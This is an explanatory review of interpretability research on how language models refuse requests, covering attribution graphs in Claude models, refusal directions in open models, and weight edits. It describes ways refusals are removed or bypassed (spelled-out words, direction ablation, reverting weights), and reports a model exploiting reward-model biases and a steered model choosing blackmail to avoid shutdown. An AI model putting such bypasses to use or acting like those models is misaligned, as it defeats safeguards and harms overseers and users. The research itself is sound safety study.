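Suppressing the harmful-request features was the most informative of the three tests. The model still wrote about the danger but no longer refused, so recognising a danger and refusing because of it are at least partly separate steps. Zhao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about open models by comparing directions in the residual stream. The evidence from Claude is narrower, with one prompt and one reply per test, but it also identifies the particular danger that led to the refusal.

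A reply that begins with "I" can also be a refusal to answer a question about an unfamiliar name. When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model apologised because of its "can't answer" features. Almost any conversation activates these features by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. Activating "known answer" features on the same question made the model name a seemingly random sport. But activating the "unknown name" features on a question about Michael Jordan did not cause a refusal, although the graph suggested that it should, so the graph captured only part of the mechanism.

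### Harmful-request features on other prompts

To find out whether the bleach and ammonia chain was typical, the researchers looked at feature connections that do not depend on any one prompt. The vector one feature writes and the vector another reads determine a fixed connection strength. Many strong connections rarely matter because the two features are seldom active together, so the researchers also weighted each connection by how the features behave on real text.

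"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the inputs of a general "harmful request" feature to features for particular harmful topics, including assassination, blackmail and criminals, and traces its outputs to refusal features in later layers. The paper also builds graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and ranks features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they were strongly connected to one another.

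The harmful-request features were often active on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's turn. Yeo and colleagues similarly found that refusal features were most active on template tokens in two open models. A map of the input that marked only the line breaks as important would be accurate, but it wouldn't show which harm the model had detected.

Lindsey and colleagues propose an explanation for how these connections arose. In pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text, it acquires separate concepts for many kinds of harm. Fine-tuning on conversations then connects them to a general "harmful request" concept, which triggers refusals. They offer three pieces of evidence:

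- Features for particular harms are mostly active in ordinary text, while general harmful-request features are mostly active in conversations.
- The features for particular harms have positive connections to the general ones.
- Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features.

The last point is weaker than it looks because a transcoder learns features for whatever occurs often in its training data, and ordinary text contains few refusals by an assistant. A transcoder trained on such text would therefore lack refusal features regardless of when the model acquired them. A stronger test would compare the same connections before and after fine-tuning.

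Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, on a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden goal, makes the idea more plausible. The model had been trained on invented documents about biases in reward models, the programs that score replies during training, and had then learned to exploit those biases. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 short conversations that the researchers tried, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. Fine-tuning seems to have tied a concept from the documents to the role of assistant, although the researchers again inferred this from the finished model.

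Shone and Dunlap did compare the neurons of fine-tuned open models with the same neurons before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. However, their models had learned hidden behaviours such as backdoors, so this result supports the general idea without testing it on refusals.

### A refusal that depends on spelling

When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for weapons. These features and the word "make" together activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for dangerous weapon requests and harmful requests. These lead the model to output the "I" of a refusal. The verb matters, because when asked how to detect a bomb, the model answers, advising the user not to touch anything suspicious, to leave the area and to call the police.

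The April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of short reports on preliminary work, describes a version in which the word was spelled "B O M B". The researchers had chosen it as a comparison for another experiment and expected the model to refuse for the same reason as before, perhaps a little less firmly. The graph looked familiar at first, as the model combined the letters into "bomb", which activated weapon features, harmful-request features and "I".

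The researchers found no features specific to making a bomb. The token "make" had only a weak edge to one early harmful-request feature, and the "bomb" features mostly fed the harmful-request features directly. If "make" contributed so little, changing it to "detect" should not affect the refusal. The model still refused when the researchers changed the word.

| Question | "bomb" | "B O M B" |
|---|---|---|
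| How to make one | Refuses | Refuses |
| How to detect one | Answers | Refuses |

A weak edge alone could not have established this, because the graph holds attention fixed and would not show any influence that "make" had on where the attention heads attend. Changing the verb tests the model's actual behaviour, and anyone could repeat the test without access to the model's internals. The graph was useful because it gave the researchers the idea for this test, which they had not planned.

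The refusal was also oddly worded. Asked how to detect a bomb, the model declined to give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", which the user had not requested. It gave the same reason when the researchers asked only "How do I detect a B O M B?", and added that a user with thoughts of violence should talk to a counsellor or someone they trust.

To find out where "creating" came from, the researchers built a second graph with that word as the target. It showed two sources, the concept of a bomb and features representing an assistant's refusal. After "I do not provide", the next words should name something the model would refuse to do, and creating a bomb fits. The researchers then suppressed each source in turn.

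| Features suppressed | Activity of features that promote "making" | How the refusal sentence continued |
|---|---|---|
| Features that promote "bomb" | Fell to 1% | With identifying or detecting particular people or groups |
| Assistant refusing | Fell to zero | With bomb detection |

Both results fit the explanation. Without the bomb concept, the model named something else it would refuse to do. Without the refusal features, it named what the user had asked about, even though it normally answers such questions. The refusal already under way therefore partly shaped the reason the model gave. Similarly, in Arditi and colleagues' yoga example, the model explained a refusal that the researchers had caused by adding a vector.

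These suppression tests explain a word in the middle of the sentence but not why the model began to refuse. The researchers' one candidate for that cause was a "bomb" feature that activates several harmful-request features. But this feature is more active on the normally spelled question about detecting a bomb, which the model answers, so it can't be the whole cause. The researchers also traced the other inputs to the early harmful-request features, but these were mostly error nodes, which stand for whatever the learned features fail to reproduce, and they could trace the cause no further.

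The researchers speculate that spelled-out words resemble attempts in the training data to get around refusals. They looked for direct evidence, such as a feature for disguised text that activated the harmful-request features, but found none. The experiment shows that the spelling changed the model's response to a harmless question and that the verb had little effect, but it doesn't show what the model detected in the spelling.

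### Misleading feature labels

The published graphs seemed to contradict this account because they included features whose displayed examples were all about making bombs. The researchers had labelled the features using an internal dataset, but the public displays used examples from a narrower open dataset. To show the difference, they wrote new prompts and measured how strongly one of the "bomb" features activated on them. The percentages are relative to its activation on the strongest public example.

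| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| A username containing "bombayrocks" | 114.9% |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
| A piece of Python code that defines a class called "Bomb" | 90.2% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

The feature responds to the word and the emoji in almost any setting. Someone who relied on the public examples would have labelled it "making a bomb" and concluded that the verb was central to the refusal.

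One of the harmful-request features was harder to interpret, so its label is less certain than that of the "bomb" feature. Its activation was 78.8% on a direct question about making a bomb and 67.6% on one about making a chemical weapon, but also 78.2% on a question about the contents of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a book known for its weapon instructions. The researchers found no short prompt that activated it as strongly as the best public examples.

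More varied examples help, but they don't show how a feature affects the output. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes two features that both respond to "green" and promote words for green. When the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second fed into features for colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when they asked for the code for green.

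They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the ranking by

$$\frac{\text{rank of the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random ranking averages 0.5. With only the passages that activated each feature most, the score was 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. The groups were deliberately difficult, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any refusal graph whose nodes are labeled from examples alone. In the bleach and ammonia case, the ablations support the labels better than the examples do.

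### Wrong answers to people with harmful aims

A refusal feature can also affect a reply that contains no refusal. The November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions in a test. Accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer.

Random guessing between two options would score 50%, and consistently choosing the wrong one would score close to zero. The result therefore looks more like interference with the model's usual way of answering than a reliable strategy for misleading the user.

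The harmful statement mostly did not change which answer the model represented as correct. A "correct answer" feature was less active than usual, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one.

The attention heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the right one, so the problem arose in the heads themselves or before them. If the heads had still selected the right option and a later component had reversed the choice, they should have continued to attend to the right one.

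That left interference with attention, which an ordinary attribution graph can't explain. The researchers therefore used Kamath and colleagues' method, which splits attention scores into terms for pairs of query and key features. Two kinds of pair mattered:

- A query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer and a key feature for a correct answer raise the score.
- A query feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" and key features for harmful content lower it.

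In ordinary text, the refuse-and-redirect feature is active when the model detects a harmful request and offers something else. In one of the heads that select answers, its interaction with the harm features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The heads attended less to content that the model had marked as harmful. Refuse-and-redirect had almost no interaction with the correct-answer features, so the heads were not avoiding correct answers as such.

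An equal penalty on both options would not change how attention divides between them, so the penalty must be larger for the right option. The made-up scores below show how this could reverse the choice.

| | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Score without the harmful statement | 4 | 1 |
| Share of attention | 95% | 5% |
| Penalty from the harm features | −5 | −1 |
| Score with the harmful statement | −1 | 0 |
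| Share of attention | 27% | 73% |

The right option still has the advantage of 3 that it gets from being correct, but the harm penalty outweighs it.

To test the mechanism, the researchers suppressed the refuse-and-redirect feature, and accuracy rose from 48.1% to 93%. They got the same result when they suppressed it only in the queries of some attention heads in the middle layers. This second test is stronger evidence because it directly changes only where those heads attend, whereas suppressing the feature everywhere could restore the answers in many ways. But the researchers found the feature and tested it on the same set of questions, so accuracy might not reach 93% on others.

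The harm features were harder to control. Suppressing the identified harm feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the answer. Strengthening it on the wrong option, to make that option seem more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene in earlier layers and in more of them. They suggest that the model may assess harm across many features and layers before the result reaches refuse-and-redirect. Some parts of the vectors that the features failed to reproduce also interacted with refuse-and-redirect, so the account of how the model assesses harm is incomplete.

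The same mechanism may affect other requests. Similar interactions appeared when a user listed medical symptoms and the model recommended a doctor instead of giving a diagnosis, and when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. Luger and colleagues found that an answer-selecting head also has a more general role. If refuse-and-redirect lowers attention in that role too, it could make the model overlook relevant content in many kinds of text, but so far the effect has been tested systematically only on the multiple-choice questions.

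The study also provides evidence about the fine-tuning hypothesis. The base model, which had only been pretrained, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements, so later training must have made the model sensitive to them. The researchers don't know whether that training created the refuse-and-redirect mechanism or extended an existing one.

### Newer models

These experiments establish causes of particular replies by Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, may refuse for different reasons. It may also refuse in different situations, because Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* reports large safety improvements over the older model. Researchers would need to repeat the spelling test and the multiple-choice questions, which require only prompts and replies, to find out whether newer models make the same mistakes. Checking whether the same features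 are responsible would also require new feature dictionaries and new interventions.

The first "I" may also be a poor target in newer models. When Haiku 4.5 reasons at length before replying, much of what leads to a refusal may happen before the reply's first token. Lindsey and colleagues explain that their graphs work badly when no single token is decisive, and that they had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens. Their tracing also loses information at every step, so errors build up over long chains of internal reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which would make this limitation more serious.

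Anthropic has tested how single features affect a refusal by Haiku 4.5, a newer model. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that it faces a shutdown and could prevent it through blackmail. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Researchers steered it with several similar-looking features related to desperation, and only one led it to choose blackmail. That feature connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. The researchers found a feature that can overturn the refusal, but they did not trace the whole route or identify what normally causes the model to refuse.

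## Whether a refusal has one pathway or many

Each graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a chain of features for one prompt, so the graphs don't show whether refusals in general share a mechanism. Evidence from open models seems to conflict. Arditi and colleagues could cause or prevent refusals in 13 models by adding or removing a single direction in each model's residual stream. But when Yeo and colleagues suppressed the harm features they had found in two models, about half of the refusal features' activity remained, which suggests that other pathways also activate those features.

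Both findings can hold, because many components can write to one direction. Suppose a model refuses when the total along the refusal direction is at least 5, and four components write 3, 2, 2 and 1, for a total of 8. Removing the direction brings the total to 0 and prevents the refusal. Removing any one component leaves at least 5, so the model still refuses. An experimenter would therefore find a single point of control by testing the direction, but would conclude that no component mattered by testing them separately.

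### Which components write the direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues looked for these components in four open models (*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, ICML 2026). In each model, they chose the layer at which removing the refusal direction prevented the most refusals. They then looked for a subset of the earlier attention layers and feed-forward blocks for which removing the direction from only those components' outputs would have the same effect. As a control, they removed the direction from only the components they had left out.

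| Model | Components in the subset | Share of the full effect | Success rate with the other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

The control supports the claim well in Gemma and Phi, where the excluded components had almost no effect even though they outnumbered the selected ones. In Qwen, the excluded components still had a considerable effect, so its refusal signal is less concentrated. The full effect in the table comes from an intervention at one point in the stream. The subsets achieved about 90% to 96% of the effect of intervening on every earlier component.

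The subsets are not unique. Components often tied as equally dispensable during the search, so Siu and colleagues repeated it, breaking the ties at random. Depending on the model, 8 to 12 components appeared in every subset, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some.

They also measured how much each component's output along the refusal direction differed between harmful and harmless prompts. Attention layers made the largest individual contributions. Feed-forward blocks tended to write toward refusal on both kinds of prompt, so they contributed less to the difference, and two blocks in Qwen wrote against refusal. The selected components together accounted for only 50% to 63% of the direction, and small contributions from components outside the subset made up the rest. So the single direction is a sum of many outputs, as in the example with four components.

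A second claim, that refusal lines up with particular coordinates of the residual stream, has weaker support. Siu and colleagues kept only the largest entries in the refusal direction, enough to make up 95% of its squared length, and the intervention still worked. This took 51% to 54% of the entries, but a random direction with normally distributed entries would need about 55%, so the refusal direction is hardly more concentrated than a random one. Randomly rotated directions had little effect in their control experiment, but this adds little support because a random direction would probably have little effect even with all its entries in use.

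### A cone of directions

There may also be more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find directions instead of subtracting one average from another. They looked for perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ such that every mixture

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

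would cause refusals when added and prevent them when removed. These mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses when the sum of two internal numbers is above 3, and the numbers are (2, 2) for a harmful prompt and (0, 0) for a harmless one. Setting either number to zero lowers the harmful prompt's sum to 2 and prevents the refusal. Adding 4 to either number makes the model refuse the harmless prompt. Every direction between the two also works, so the cone is two-dimensional even though the refusal depends only on the sum.

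Removing one direction could weaken another in later layers even when the two were perpendicular, so Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions were independent. They trained new directions, also requiring that removing one leave the others' strength nearly unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, and each prevented far more refusals than a random vector did, though the effect shrank as they added more directions. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one. Removing several averaged directions from different layers brought no such gain.

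This is good evidence that several separable signals contribute to refusal, although they may still combine at a later step. It is less clear how much the model relies on each signal with ordinary prompts. The researchers trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they had generated using the single averaged direction. They showed that adding text to a prompt could weaken one of the new directions, but they had optimised the text to do so.

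*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) also reports evidence of redundant features that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Two attribution maps that barely overlap

If a model has redundant routes, two attribution methods could identify different parts of the model and both pass a causal test. Eswar, Seth and colleagues found this in *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026) when they tested several methods on the rows of models' weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and setting the row to zero stops the layer's input from affecting that number.

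Their attribution target compared the logits of tokens that typically open a refusal with those of tokens that open a helpful reply. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Integrated Gradients to find rows that pushed the model toward a helpful reply on harmful prompts but not on similar harmless ones. They also lowered the scores of rows that mattered for ordinary text. Zeroing the top-ranked rows should therefore make the model refuse harmful requests more often.

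Both methods passed this test. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 48.8% of hateful requests. After the researchers zeroed the rows chosen by LRP, Integrated Gradients or a combination of the two, the model refused 82% to 95% of requests involving hate or crime and at most 8% of the matched harmless ones.

But the two methods chose mostly different rows. Of the rows that either method ranked in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both lists. By this measure, two lists of 100 rows that share 10 have an overlap of about 5% (10 of 190). The overlap was similarly small in all four models tested.

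The attribution methods might have found the right layers but not the right rows, in which case zeroing any rows in those layers would have the same effect. To check this, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B then refused harmful requests.

| Type of request | Rows chosen by LRP | Random rows in the same layers |
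|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within a layer matters, but the researchers ran this control only for LRP and only on this model. They didn't show that the different rows chosen by Integrated Gradients would also pass it.

The edits also weakened the model's mathematics and made it refuse more harmless questions. For medical and legal requests, the researchers had to zero about 10% of the rows, and the model lost nearly all its ability to solve mathematics problems. The edits for hate and crime lowered the score on the same mathematics test by 22 to 34 percentage points. On a set of harmless questions chosen to look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

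Different sets of rows can have the same effect. Suppose ten rows each add 1 to the score for a helpful reply, and the score for a refusal is 6. Zeroing any five of the rows lowers the helpful reply's score to 5, so the model refuses. One method might choose the first five and another the last five. Either choice would produce a refusal, while zeroing random rows elsewhere would not. No single row would be necessary.

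An attribution map can therefore identify a sufficient set of parts without identifying the mechanism. Eswar and colleagues claim only that their rows are sufficient and that random rows are not. The rows worked against refusal before the researchers removed them, so the experiment shows how to make the model more likely to refuse, but not which parts normally detect a harmful request.

### Why a stable ranking is not proof

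Researchers sometimes trust a ranking because it stays the same when they recompute it on other data. To test whether stable rankings were also accurate, Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama 3.1 8B on 8 text samples and again on 128. They then zeroed the 30% of rows with the lowest scores and measured perplexity on ordinary text, which should stay low if those rows were unimportant.

| Ranking method | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after zeroing |
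|---|---|---|
| Weights combined with activations (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP and Integrated Gradients combined | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst, so a ranking's stability does not show that it measures the right property. Average activation is easy to measure consistently, but a row with small outputs can still be essential. Ranking rows by average activation also failed on refusals, where zeroing the highest-ranked rows lowered refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%.

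### Learning a ranking from whole replies

Matryoshka Attribution, the method that came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, learns one ranking by training with many different set sizes $k$. During training it doesn't make an all-or-nothing choice of the top $k$ components, but gives every component a weight

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where $s_i$ is the component's learned score, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the weights add up to $k$. The weight is the share of the component's own activation that stays in place.

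Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With $k = 1$ their weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and with $k = 2$ they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Increasing $k$ raises every weight without changing their order, so the larger sets contain the smaller ones. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients. Further steps let the scores reflect the effects of changing many components together.

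Researchers studying refusal ranked weights instead of activations. They compared two Llama chat models with the base models Meta had trained them from, looking for the weight changes responsible for refusals. Another model judged whole replies, and reinforcement learning used its verdicts to adjust the ranking scores. Judging whole replies avoids the need for a stand-in such as the first token.

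In Llama 3.1 8B, returning 1% of the weights to their base values removed most refusals, with little change on most tests of general ability. Llama 3.2 1B required 2%. For comparison, the researchers selected the same number of weights using Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that samples random points along the path. Returning those weights removed somewhat fewer refusals and did much more damage to the models' ability to follow instructions. Learning which weights to return therefore seems to pick out ones more specific to refusal. But both selections removed most refusals, so neither can be assumed to be the only one that works.

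The selected weights in the 8-billion-parameter model were concentrated in the second quarter of the layers and in the value matrices of attention heads. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they were spread over nearly the whole network, with slightly fewer in the early layers. A small set of weights can therefore still be widely spread. The comparison included only one model of each size, so it doesn't establish that size caused the difference.

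### How the training method changes the components

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the method used to train a model to refuse affects which parts of the model produce the refusal. They trained three base models with each of three methods. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example replies. The second also uses supervised fine-tuning, but adds written reasoning about whether a request is safe before each reply. The third, ORPO, trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

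They then used activation patching to measure how much individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks promoted or opposed refusal.

| Model | Example replies | Replies with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | One late attention head that opposes refusal | The last feed-forward block, which promotes it | Spread over feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma 2 9B | Spread evenly over heads and blocks | Two late feed-forward blocks with opposite effects | Spread evenly over heads and blocks |
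| Qwen3 8B | Late feed-forward blocks that promote refusal | A late feed-forward block that opposes it | Late feed-forward blocks that promote refusal |

The most consistent result was that, in all three models, the refusal directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the middle or later layers after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually after training with reasoning.

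Nguyen and colleagues' ORPO comparison varied the amount of training data as well as the training method, although they describe only the method as varying. ORPO requires pairs of replies, so they used 11,179 prompts for it instead of the 20,000 they used for ordinary fine-tuning. They also used only one random seed. When they ran one finished Gemma model twice under the same conditions, 7% of harmless prompts changed from refused to answered.

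Some of the component rankings are uncertain too. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the rankings for Gemma had a correlation of 0.45 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after training with reasoning. When many components have nearly equal effects, small changes can reorder them. It is safer to conclude that refusal is widely spread in those two models than to name the most important heads.

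### Making refusals more selective

If an attribution map shows which parts of a model matter for refusal, changing only those parts should make the model refuse more harmful requests with fewer side effects. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu tested this in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (February 2026). They used attribution patching with Integrated Gradients to rank the output channels of feed-forward blocks by their importance for refusal. They then trained the model to refuse a category of harmful request, changing only the top 15% to 20% of channels, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

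They included two useful controls. One allowed changes in the feed-forward output weights without using the map, and the other allowed changes only in the channels that the map ranked lowest. These are the refusal rates for requests about crime and for harmless requests:

| Where training could change weights | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
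|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | 42.2% | 1.2% | 34.8% | 0.4% |
| Feed-forward outputs, no map | 86.0% | 15.4% | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| Highest-ranked channels | 83.6% | 2.6% | 90.8% | 2.8% |
| Lowest-ranked channels | 65.0% | 1.2% | 79.8% | 2.8% |

For Llama, the map helped the model refuse crime requests without refusing many harmless ones. Across the five categories, training the highest-ranked channels led to a refusal rate on harmful requests about 20 percentage points higher than training the lowest-ranked ones. In Gemma the average advantage was only about 4 points, and on health requests, training the lowest-ranked channels led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Even in Llama, training the lowest-ranked channels raised refusals well above their original level. A successful edit therefore shows that training can produce refusals through the chosen weights,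 but not that the original model relied on them. Kasliwal and colleagues also used only one random seed.

The edited models became better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but not at refusing only one category of harm. Training Llama to refuse crime also raised its refusals of hateful requests on another benchmark from 76% to 95%, and of requests in a group that included legal advice from 65% to 100%. The maps for different categories overlapped by 57% on average, whereas random sets of that size would overlap by about 11%. Eswar and colleagues found less overlap in Qwen3-8B. Hate and crime shared many rows, as did medical and legal requests, but the overlap between these two pairs was at most 13%.

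The maps also differ on where refusal is located in Llama 3.1 8B. The channels that Kasliwal and colleagues selected were mostly in the early layers and the last one. Arora and colleagues found the highest concentration in the second quarter of the layers. In Eswar and colleagues' experiments, LRP pointed mainly to late layers and Integrated Gradients to early ones. The maps differ partly because one group looked for weights that fine-tuning had changed and another for rows that opposed refusal. Kasliwal and colleagues also considered only feed-forward outputs, so their map could not have included the attention weights that Arora and colleagues found.
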